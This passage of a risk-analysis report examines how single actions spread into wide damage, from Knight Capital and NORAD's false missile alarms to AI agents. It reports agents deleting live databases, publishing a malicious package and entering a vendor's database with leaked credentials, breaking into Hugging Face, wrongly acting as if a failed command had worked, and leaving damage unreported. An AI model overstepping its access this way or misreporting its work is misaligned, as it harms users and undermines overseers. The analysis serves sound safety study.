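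A trading halt shortens the time in the formula even if nobody has found the cause. But these halts respond to prices, so at Knight they stopped trading in only some of the affected stocks while the router kept sending orders for others. A limit on Knight's total position would have stopped all the orders. A similar limit would not have helped in 2010, because the mutual fund company intended to make its sale.

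### One instruction that starts an automated process

An AI agent could start the same kind of repetition with a single tool call. Suppose the bakery chain asks an agent to refund customers for a spoiled delivery. The agent writes and runs a short program that doesn't record which refunds it has paid, so it keeps going back to the top of the list. If it pays ten refunds of $20 a second, it spends $12,000 a minute. If the agent starts it on Friday evening and nobody checks it for 60 hours, the formula gives $43 million, though the bakery's account would be empty long before then. A $5,000 limit at the payment company would stop it after 25 seconds.

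Whether this counts as one action depends on what the count is for. The agent made one decision and one tool call, and every refund followed without another decision. It is therefore one action when measuring how much damage a single mistake can do, and all the refunds are part of that damage. By the same reasoning, Knight's 4 million trades resulted from one bad installation, though the failed repair was a second action that made the damage worse.

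Counting each refund separately makes more sense when the question is how to stop the damage, because the bakery could prevent all the later refunds by stopping the program. A person approving the agent's call would have seen only a reasonable request to start some refunds. A limit on the program's total payments would work even if both the agent and the person had missed the error.

An agent's mistake is easier to contain when the agent repeats it through its own tool calls than when a separate program it started repeats it. The agent has to read each result and write the next action, which takes time and gives it some chance to notice that something is wrong. A separate program runs at full speed without the agent's input, and may continue after the agent has reported the task finished and shut down.

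Knight's failed repair is also relevant because several agents in earlier sections, including the one at PocketOS, did their damage while trying to fix or tidy something. An agent in an emergency like Knight's might well have removed the newest code too. It would be safer to let such an agent disconnect the router immediately but require a person's approval to change the code. Immediate disconnection works for a trading program, which can simply stop, but not for a power grid.

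## False alarms in missile warning

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, whereas stock exchanges could cancel some mistaken trades. If a government believed a false warning and fired back, the other side would come under real attack and could retaliate. Nuclear command is therefore the clearest route from one false input to a global catastrophe (roughly 10 million deaths or more). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that each of the nine nuclear-armed states has enough weapons to cause destruction on a global scale.

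Any damage from a false missile warning would come from what people did while they believed it. In 1979 and 1980, false alarms led US forces to begin preparing for war, and in 2018 people across Hawaii received a false alert that a missile was on its way. People or ordinary computers caused these alarms, and no AI agent was involved.

### Test data on live screens in November 1979

NORAD, a joint command of the United States and Canada, uses radar and satellite data to warn of an attack on North America. In 1979 its computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, processed this data and sent warnings to other command posts. On November 9 the computers falsely reported a mass Soviet attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review for Congress, found that simulated data had entered the live system. NORAD was testing software on the same computers that handled real warnings.

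It is less clear who or what put the data there. In a common version, which the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats, a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, calls this a distortion and says that test software simulating an attack somehow fed the regular warning display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

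The false attack appeared at the same time in the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Ten fighters took off. The plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

Staff recognised the alarm as false by checking the sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. About six minutes after the preparations began, satellite data also failed to confirm an attack. The checks worked because the false data had entered at the central computer, so the sensors were still working correctly.

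NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to President Jimmy Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

### A faulty component in June 1980

The next failure had a different cause, so the separate test site could not prevent it. NORAD checked its communication lines by continually sending other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On June 3, 1980, a faulty component began replacing some of the zeros with twos, so the messages showed 2 missiles launched from submarines, and then 200.

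Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, while the president's airborne command post moved into position but stayed on the ground. Commanders stopped the preparations because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual.

NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, and on June 6 they produced almost the same false warning. According to a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), some bomber crews started their engines again.

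The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again. The evidence that the message was poorly designed is stronger. NORAD replaced the line checks with ordinary test messages and added a program to compare each outgoing warning with the data behind it. From then on, its commander also had to release every warning.

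One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm came in the early morning and a fault that turned zeros into twos could produce 2,200. But Gates also mentions exercise tapes, which fit the November alarm.

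### Hawaii's alert of January 2018

Hawaii's false alert went to the public and had no connection to the systems that launch weapons. The case is useful here because investigators reconstructed one person's mistake almost minute by minute. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications.

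On January 13 a supervisor at the state's emergency agency ran an unannounced drill during a shift change, playing a recording to three officers on duty. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the words "this is not a drill". One officer, who reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", chose the live missile alert at 8:07 a.m. from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The officer then clicked yes on a confirmation prompt, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", which was the same for live alerts and tests.

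McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators that the four national mobile carriers and most broadcasters passed the alert on within seconds, as the system is designed to work. None of them had the discretion to question it.

The agency knew of the mistake almost immediately, because the alert sounded on the officer's own phone at 8:08. At 8:12 it cancelled further transmission but could not recall messages people had already received. It had no correction prepared and first announced the mistake on social media, at 8:20. The governor was slower to share the news because he did not know his Twitter password. The official correction reached phones and broadcasters at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

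The officer refused to speak to the FCC, which at first could not judge whether the officer had really believed the attack was real. The FCC's final report accepted the officer's account, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

No rule required a second person to approve an alert. McGinnis concluded that such a rule would have prevented the mistake, because only this officer thought the attack was real. The agency now requires two people for both tests and real alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018).

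### What stands between a warning and a launch

Independent sensors give people a way to check a warning. Suppose two warning systems each show a false attack in one of every 10,000 ten-minute periods, or about five times a year. If their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong in the same period only about once in 1,900 years. But if both send their data through one computer that shows a false attack every ten years, anyone who sees only that computer's screen will be misled that often. In 1979 and 1980 the warning computers failed this way, and staff found out by checking what the sensors had detected.

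People also judge whether a warning makes sense. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* summarises an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando about the best-known example. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a warning of five American missiles. The rules required him to report an attack, but he did not because he reasoned that a real first strike would use far more missiles. Orlando believes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported one, but that assumes none of them would have waited for other sensors to confirm the attack.

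Two-person rules apply later, when someone carries out an order. American missile crews work in pairs so that an officer who is confused or acting without orders cannot launch alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and the crew checks that the order is genuine without checking whether the attack is real. The rule therefore does little against a false warning that has already convinced the president.

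A second person helps most when that person has different information. In Hawaii, the other officers understood that they were in an exercise. In 1979, a second officer looking at the same false display would have had no reason to object.

### The argument about short decision times

Critics argue that these barriers weaken when there is little time to use them. By the 1970s, US satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from the Soviet Union, but missiles launched from a submarine near the coast left only three to seven minutes. The six minutes needed to check the satellites in 1979 would have used up most or all of that time. William Odom, the military aide who took a call about another false alarm that October, wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).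 Orlando warns that newer missiles could leave as little as three minutes.

A government can avoid a rushed response to an alarm by waiting. This does no harm if the alarm is false, but if the attack is real, the government may lose its missiles on the ground. In the late 1970s, US war plans began to include launching under attack, before the enemy's missiles landed. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, argued that this weakened an earlier safeguard of confirming an attack before launching.

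The counterargument is that no false alarm has ever led to a launch. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, an article by the defence commentator Huessy, uses a Senate inquiry from 1980 to argue that the false warnings did not come close to causing a war. The preparations made during the alarms partly support this view, since a bomber crew that has started its engines can shut them down. Getting bombers ready to take off also makes them harder to destroy, which reduces the pressure to fire early.

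But the other side may see those preparations and respond with its own. When journalists asked in 1980 whether this could start a chain reaction, a US official could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. Scott Sagan, who studies failures in organisations, argues that the same alarms could have had worse consequences during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

### What a record of near misses can prove

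When NORAD's commander thought an attack was possible, senior officers held a threat assessment conference by telephone. GAO lists five in about eight months.

| Date | What caused the warning |
|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A radar mistook part of an old rocket falling from orbit for a missile |
| November 9, 1979 | Simulated data entered the live computers |
| March 15, 1980 | The Soviet Union launched four missiles for training, and one seemed to be heading towards the United States |
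| June 3, 1980 | A faulty component put false numbers in messages |
| June 6, 1980 | The same component failed again during testing |

The White House memo describes the response on June 6 as stopping short of such a conference, so the true number may be four.

These cases show that false warnings can get far enough to start military preparations. The five safe outcomes are weak evidence of how often people would reject a false warning, because even if each alarm had a 45% chance of leading to a launch, all five would still have passed safely about one time in twenty. The details are more reassuring, since each time the staff had a specific reason for doubt, such as radars that detected nothing.

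Relations with Moscow were already poor in 1979 and worse by June 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, but neither alarm came during a direct confrontation. False warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and no launch followed. This is the best evidence that the barriers can hold under great tension, though it comes from a single crisis.

GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony from the mid-1980s, reports that false events continued after the repairs. According to Blair, the later failures did not trigger alert measures, so NORAD seems to have become better at recognising false warnings than at preventing them. This record partly supports the early-warning premise. NORAD corrected each fault after an alarm, but the November alarm did not lead it to find the dangerous message format that caused the next one.

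### AI in warning and planning

There is no public evidence that any country lets an AI agent launch nuclear weapons, but governments are adding AI to the work that comes before a launch decision. According to Kimball, the head of US Strategic Command, which now runs the country's nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission, where they are used to analyse large amounts of data. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon still gives nuclear uses of AI a low priority compared with general planning and intelligence.

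AI could make false alarms rarer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or spot a faulty sensor. Agahi also warns that the software may lack the political context needed to tell whether a launch is an attack.

In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for software that combines radar, satellite and intelligence data into one picture of missile threats within five seconds. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the software must support both automated responses and human analysts. The request, as reported, does not involve nuclear launch. But the software could recreate the weakness of 1979 if officers came to rely on the combined picture and could no longer check each sensor separately.

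Political commitments mostly concern the final decision:

- In November 2024 China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.
- In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.
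- On December 4, 2026, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

The United States had already committed to human control when it voted against the UN resolution, so a vote against the resolution does not show that a government wants automated launch.

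Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this principle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person would still give the order, but might have neither the time nor the information to reject the advice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

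Some governments may also see an advantage in removing people from the decision to launch. In *Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz describe an experiment that presented British members of parliament and the public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Participants found the threat more convincing, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, but a few officers in a bunker still had to start the launch.

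An AI agent could cause a false alarm without having authority over weapons. If it maintained warning software and its credentials covered both the test and live systems, one tool call could send a simulated attack to the live screens. The agent at PocketOS made a similar mistake when it tried to fix a test system and deleted live data.

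## What decides whether damage spreads

How far damage spreads and how serious it becomes are separate questions, and both depend mostly on the system that receives the command. NORAD's false warnings reached several command posts at once and did no lasting harm, while Knight Capital's error stayed inside one firm and nearly ruined it.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "wide" means the harm reached many organisations or the public but has not been shown to pass the legal threshold for catastrophe. "Threshold" means the estimated cost passed a billion dollars, whatever conduct caused it.

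| Case and action | Who or what acted | How the damage travelled | What stopped it | Time to repair | Highest level of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026: deleted a database volume | AI agent | None | The provider's separate backups | 2 to 3 days | Local |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026: removed the live platform | AI agent, with the owner's approval | None | A snapshot the owner could not see | 24 hours | Local |
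| Cost Explorer, 2025: deleted a live environment | AI agent, reportedly | Fan-out | Other services did not need the tool | 13 hours | Wide |
| PyPI exercise: published a malicious package | AI agent | Fan-out | The registry removed the package | Under 1 hour to remove it | Wide, but only 15 systems |
| left-pad, 2016: removed 273 packages | Person | Fan-out and cascade | The registry restored the package | 2.5 hours | Wide |
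| Amazon S3, 2017: removed too many servers | Person | Fan-out and cascade | A full restart | 4 hours 17 minutes | Wide |
| DynamoDB, 2025: emptied an address record | Ordinary automation | Fan-out and cascade | Engineers restored the record and held back new work | 14.5 hours | Wide |
| Microsoft email, 2026: released a faulty fix, then moved traffic | People and ordinary automation | Cascade | Engineers updated the servers in groups | 24 hours | Threshold, by one estimate |
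| CrowdStrike, 2024: sent a faulty file | People | Fan-out | Withdrawal, then repairs by hand | 11 days to reach 99% | Threshold |
| Southwest blackout, 2011: opened a switch too early | Person | Cascade | The area separated from the rest of the grid | 12 hours | Wide |
| Air traffic, 2026: installed a router | Person | Fan-out and repetition | The FAA halted departures while engineers found the source | Under 5 hours, then a weekend of rescheduling | Wide |
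| Knight Capital, 2012: left old code on one server | Person | Repetition | The trading stopped after 45 minutes | Most of the money never came back | Local |
| Stock market, 2010: sold futures at any price | Ordinary automation, on a person's instruction | Repetition and cascade | A five-second trading halt, then returning buyers | About 35 minutes | Wide |
| NORAD, 1979: showed a simulated attack | Unknown | Fan-out | Staff checked the sensors | Minutes | No lasting harm |
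| Hawaii, 2018: sent a live missile alert | Person | Fan-out | An official correction | 38 minutes | Wide |

AI agents acted in four of the 15 cases, and none of those four came near the threshold. This is weak evidence on whether agents are more careful than people, because the agents mostly had access to less important systems. The proportions are also unreliable, since many of these cases became famous because the damage spread.

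Services that engineers could fix centrally were working again within about a day, even when millions of people depended on them. CrowdStrike's customers took much longer to recover because the damage was on millions of separate machines.

### Fan-out

When one action reaches many systems at once,

loss = systems reached × loss per system × share not recovered

Suppose a faulty update reaches 10,000 companies. Each would lose $2 million without backups, but backups reduce the total loss to 5% of what it would have been. The loss is 10,000 × $2 million × 0.05, or $1 billion. If the vendor had stopped after sending the update to 1% of the companies, the loss would have been $10 million. If the update had reached all 10,000 and erased every backup, the loss would have been $20 billion.

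Because the three numbers multiply, keeping any one of them small limits the total loss. Staged release reduces the number of systems reached, narrow permissions reduce the loss in each, and separate backups reduce the share that is permanent. After the 2017 outage, AWS also brought forward a plan to divide S3's index into small partitions called cells. If a service has 20 equal cells, a bad command to one cell affects about 5% of customers, but this protection is lost if a single command can go to all 20.

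In a very large failure, the three numbers can also rise together, because everyone needs the same technicians at once and backups may fail along with the originals. Multiplying figures from small incidents can therefore underestimate a large one.

### Cascades

Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure causes R more on average, those cause R × R, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the initial failure, is

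1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

| R | Expected total from one failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Raising R from 0.9 to 0.99, a 10% increase, multiplies the expected damage by ten. Nobody would notice the difference until something failed.

The formula doesn't apply when R is above 1, because each round of failures is on average larger than the one before. At R = 1.5, the tenth round contains about 58 failures on average, and the running total is about 170. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, as it would for independent random events, about 42% of cascades at R = 1.5 still die out by chance. The others keep growing until they run out of connected equipment or somebody cuts the connections. Several failures in such a system can therefore stay small before one spreads to nearly all of it.

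The most direct measurement of R on a real grid is in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017), which analyzes 10,942 automatic line outages recorded over 14 years by a large North American utility. It groups outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, and starts a new generation within the cascade after any gap of more than a minute. Of the 6,687 resulting cascades, 84% stopped at the first generation. R was 0.28, so each initial outage led to an average of about 1.4 outages in total, including itself.

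Cascades during bad weather had an R of 0.55, compared with 0.13 for other cascades. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because storms bring down many lines independently and the method counts a second line as part of the cascade if it fails within the hour.

An average over 14 years can look safe even if a few days were dangerous. R can also rise during a cascade, as it did in Microsoft's email outage and the 2011 blackout, where each failure added to the load on the parts that still worked.

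Two networks that are stable on their own can also become unstable when connected. Suppose each failure in a power grid causes an average of 0.5 further failures in the grid and 0.6 in the phone network, and each phone failure causes 0.5 in its own network and 0.6 in the grid. An engineer who studies either network alone finds an R of 0.5, but R for the connected pair is 1.1. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) handles the general case by putting these averages in a matrix, whose largest eigenvalue serves as R.

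### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that they have little slack and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Small faults then combine, and the damage spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from how the system is built.

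Perrow also thought the two properties require opposite kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate and improvise, while operators of a tightly coupled system need to follow a central plan exactly. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. The spare Enactor that emptied DynamoDB's address record is an example. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

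Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that had run hazardous systems for years with very few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organisations combine the two styles. Crews follow rank and procedure in routine work, but in an emergency the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor can halt landings on a carrier. These organisations also train constantly, take small errors seriously and keep spare staff as well as equipment.

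Both sides can be right, because a well-run organisation can make accidents rare without making them impossible. Whether that is good enough depends on how severe the worst accident could be. Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) credits Sagan with showing how political pressure and bureaucratic interests add to the technical danger.

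Perrow's theory is hard to test, since even a long safe record does not rule out a future accident. It also fits some of these cases poorly. Knight had no written procedure for checking an installation, and grid operators in 2011 were breaking a rule they knew. Those failures look more like ordinary neglect than faults that careful people could not have foreseen.

The Berkeley research gives only limited reassurance about shared software, because an aircraft carrier has one commander, a large budget and a trained crew, while a package used by thousands of companies may have one unpaid maintainer.

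Careful organisations can also gradually become careless. Sociologists call this "normalization of deviance", a term from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. People break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they regard the violation as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that this is now happening in AI development.

If accidents come from interactions, nobody can show that an agent is safe by testing the model alone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, describes safety as a property of the whole system, one that is hard to express in terms of its components. The agent at PocketOS would have done no serious harm if its token had given it access to only the test system.

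### Heavy-tailed losses

A distribution of losses is heavy-tailed if its chance of very large values falls more slowly than an exponential curve, a standard definition that *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) uses for cyber losses. If losses averaged $1 million and followed an exponential distribution, only one in 22,000 would exceed $10 million, and one in 485 million would exceed $20 million. Many heavy-tailed losses instead roughly follow a power law, in which

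chance of a loss above x ∝ 1 / x^α

If α is 1, doubling the size of a loss only halves its probability. The smaller α is, the more of the total loss comes from a few enormous events.

Blackouts fit this pattern. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) cites North American records in which blackout sizes follow a power law. Fitting one curve to all the data suggests that α is below 1, but Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart point out in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) that better methods, which concentrate on the largest blackouts, put it above 1. If α were 1.2, blackouts affecting at least 50 million people, like the one in 2003, would be about 13 times rarer than those affecting at least six million, like the one in 2011. In about 60 years, North America has had two blackouts that affected at least 30 million people, in 1965 and 2003. That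 is too few for a precise estimate, but enough that they shouldn't be treated as freak events.

Cyber losses appear to have an even heavier tail. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) measured how many people's personal information was lost in each incident and found an α of about 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) looked at financial losses from 2008 to 2020 and found that most business sectors had an α below 1, which implies an "infinite mean". Each loss is finite, but the average of past losses never settles because eventually a new event is large enough to raise it again.

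If α is 0.7, total losses in Maillart and Sornette's formula grow in proportion to time raised to the power 1/0.7. Over a period ten times as long, the total is about 27 times as large, so the average loss per event is about 2.7 times as large. An insurer that set prices from the average loss in the early years would charge too little, even if it had recorded every loss correctly and the danger had not changed.

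These cyber figures include thefts and leaks, which spread differently from a mistaken deletion, so they don't give the right α for agents. They are still a reason to distrust averages of agents' past losses.

#### Why the tails are heavy

When R is exactly 1, every cascade eventually stops, but the expected total size is infinite and the sizes follow a power law. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) reports an α of 1/2 at this critical point in a simple model of overloaded power lines, so a cascade 100 times larger is only ten times rarer. The paper describes the model as too simplistic to capture how real power networks behave.

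Nesti and colleagues think the unequal sizes of cities matter more. When a failure cuts off part of a grid, the size of the blackout depends mainly on the largest city in that part. City sizes follow a power law, so blackout sizes do too. This explanation better fits an α above 1 and the low R that Dobson and colleagues measured, although R may be much higher just before a large blackout.

Maillart and Sornette explain cyber losses similarly. A few organisations are vastly larger than the rest, and an organisation's largest possible loss grows faster than its size. On both accounts, ordinary mistakes can cause a few enormous losses because a few of the things they can hit are enormous. An average from agents that worked on small databases is therefore a poor guide to the losses from an agent that maintains a system the size of DynamoDB.

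### What would turn an outage into a catastrophe

Most of the harm in the table was lost time. People can't get the time back, but the loss stops growing once the service returns. Destroyed data or equipment can keep causing harm for months.

Whether a loss can be reversed usually depends on preparations made before the mistake, such as logs of each change or backups that the agent can read but not alter. Vanlightly notes in *Remediation* that some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that someone has already read. People also need to know what the agent changed. Kaya and colleagues found that the agent left no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the damaging trials in their database experiment, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting.

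Whether people die depends on whether repair takes longer than they can safely manage without the service. Office workers can manage without email for weeks. A town without clean water has a few days, a patient on a ventilator may have only as long as the battery lasts, and a missile launched by mistake leaves no time for repair. A 24-hour interruption is therefore expensive for Microsoft's customers but could kill patients in a hospital with no working generator.

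An outage becomes much more dangerous if the tools needed to repair it fail too. In October 2025, AWS had to repair some of its own internal tools before engineers could continue the recovery. For almost three hours, customers also could not open support requests. The support centre had switched to another region as planned, and it could bypass the account system if that system stopped responding. But the account system instead returned incorrect responses, which blocked legitimate customers from the support centre.

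An agent can be unreliable at repairing damage for a related reason. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had succeeded and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in that folder. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to rely on people and systems outside the agent, because the false assumption that caused the damage also undermines the repair.

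The main means of repair did not stay out of action for more than a few hours in any of the 15 cases, so technicians could travel, phone each other and buy parts. A long regional blackout could prevent all three and also cut off the technicians' drinking water. A nuclear war would cause irreversible damage, kill people immediately and destroy whatever people needed for recovery.

### The first four premises

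Credentials confined the first effect of nearly every action. The clearest exception is the agent in the PyPI exercise, which went on to use leaked credentials to enter a security vendor's database. But the harm still spread widely in 11 of the 15 cases, so confining an action's first effect does not reliably contain the damage that follows.

The ownership premise holds for Amazon's and Microsoft's outages, in which every failed server belonged to the company that made the mistake. It fails for CrowdStrike, whose release system put the faulty file on its customers' computers. Any vendor that automatically updates its customers' machines could spread a fault the same way.

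The table supports the recovery premise well for data, because none of these actions permanently destroyed the data of many organisations. The financial losses were harder to reverse, both at Knight and at the companies that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted. Recovery from a mass deletion remains untested.

The evidence is most mixed for the premise about redundancy and checks. It failed when the backup depended on the same thing as the original, as with CrowdStrike's customers and the FAA's backup lines. It held at NORAD, where staff could check the radar sites separately.

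### Whether a single action caused the damage

Some safety researchers would object to describing these events as the result of one action. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Cook argues that complex systems have so many defences that a disaster requires several failures together, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to name a root cause. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), an essay for software engineers, makes the same argument and suggests that engineers name one anyway because they find failure uncomfortable to discuss and want the investigation to be over, and because hindsight makes the cause look simple.

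The investigations mostly support Cook. CrowdStrike blamed a "confluence" of problems rather than any one of them. The Cost Explorer outage required both the misconfigured role that Amazon blamed and the agent's reported decision. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it still faults the models because it thinks a model should behave well even when other safeguards fail.

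Saying that a single action caused these accidents is therefore a poor explanation, although one action can be enough given the condition the system is already in. On September 8, 2011, the grid was already too weak to withstand losing the Arizona line, so one technician's mistake was enough to cause a blackout.

Cook also argues that complex systems always contain hidden faults and normally run with some of their defences already broken. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. A bad command gets past all three once in 1,000 attempts if they fail independently, but once in ten if one mistaken assumption disables them all together. CrowdStrike's failure was closer to the shared-assumption case, because none of its checks compared the new rule with the values that the sensor actually supplied.

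The cause people blame for an accident also affects the remedy they choose. Cook warns that fixes aimed at the last human error do little good, because the same combination of faults is unlikely to recur, and that they often make the system more complex. That criticism would apply to a label warning Amazon's engineers to type more carefully, but much less to the minimum capacity that AWS built into its removal tool, which works no matter who sends the command.

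## How likely an AI agent is to issue a command that spreads

The fifth premise of the objection is that an agent with poor judgement will show it in small failures, and that companies will then keep it away from systems where a mistake could spread. Most of the earlier cases provide little evidence about this, because people or ordinary automation caused them. Tests of agents and how companies decide which systems agents can access provide better evidence.

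### The competence argument

Important systems are hard to work on, so an agent has probably done thousands of smaller jobs before anyone considers giving it access to such a system. By then, people have probably seen many of the ways the agent goes wrong.

Anthropic (2025) used a version of this argument in its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own. The model sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong and tried to use functions that did not exist. Anthropic wrote that this unreliability greatly limited how widely it used the model and what it let the model do. Anthropic also expected that if Opus 4 attempted anything as complicated as sabotaging an experiment, the model would fail visibly and staff would respond by adding safeguards.

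The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports the argument. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), citing Hugging Face's own account, reports that the break-in took "tens of thousands of automated actions". Anthropic says the agent in the PyPI exercise also went to "extensive lengths" to upload its package. A clumsy agent could have done neither, and a long sequence of actions gives people many chances to step in. But those chances help little if nobody is watching closely, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems anyway.

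### Access follows usefulness

Those attacks were long because the agents had no credentials for their targets and had to find a way in. An agent that already holds a valid credential needs much less skill. The small models that Kaya and colleagues tested failed most of their ordinary tasks on the Valkey database but could still wipe it with one short command.

The argument therefore depends on how companies decide which agents get credentials. Companies give agents access to get work done, so the agent that finishes the most work tends to get the most access. But an agent can be good at finishing work and bad at judging consequences, and a manager can see the first much more easily than the second.

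Better judgement may not reduce the total danger either. In a passage quoted in Hacker News' *System Card*, Anthropic compares its model Claude Mythos Preview to a seasoned mountain guide. The guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the guide for harder climbs in more remote places, so they may end up in greater danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, gives some evidence of this effect. The model used its tools recklessly less often than earlier models, but incidents still increased, which Anthropic thinks happened mainly because people were using the model for more things. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per call but a company gives it 100 times as many calls, it makes ten times as many mistakes in total.

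For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early version of the model before staff could use it widely, to check whether it would damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on February 24, 2026, but early internal versions still took some reckless actions. A day of testing can expose an agent that fails often but is unlikely to expose one that fails once in 100,000 tasks.

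Other companies have added checks only after a failure. Amazon began requiring peer review for access to live systems after the outage involving Kiro. Replit and Railway sensibly made their platforms safer after their deletions. But a safer platform also makes it easier to keep trusting agents with live data, whereas the premise is that people will trust them with less.

### What the tests count

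For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a test of destructive actions in a simulated live service. The agent takes over a partly completed task that is hard to finish without side effects. It has little time, and nobody is available to answer questions. Another AI model simulates the result of each tool call, so the agent can't damage real systems.

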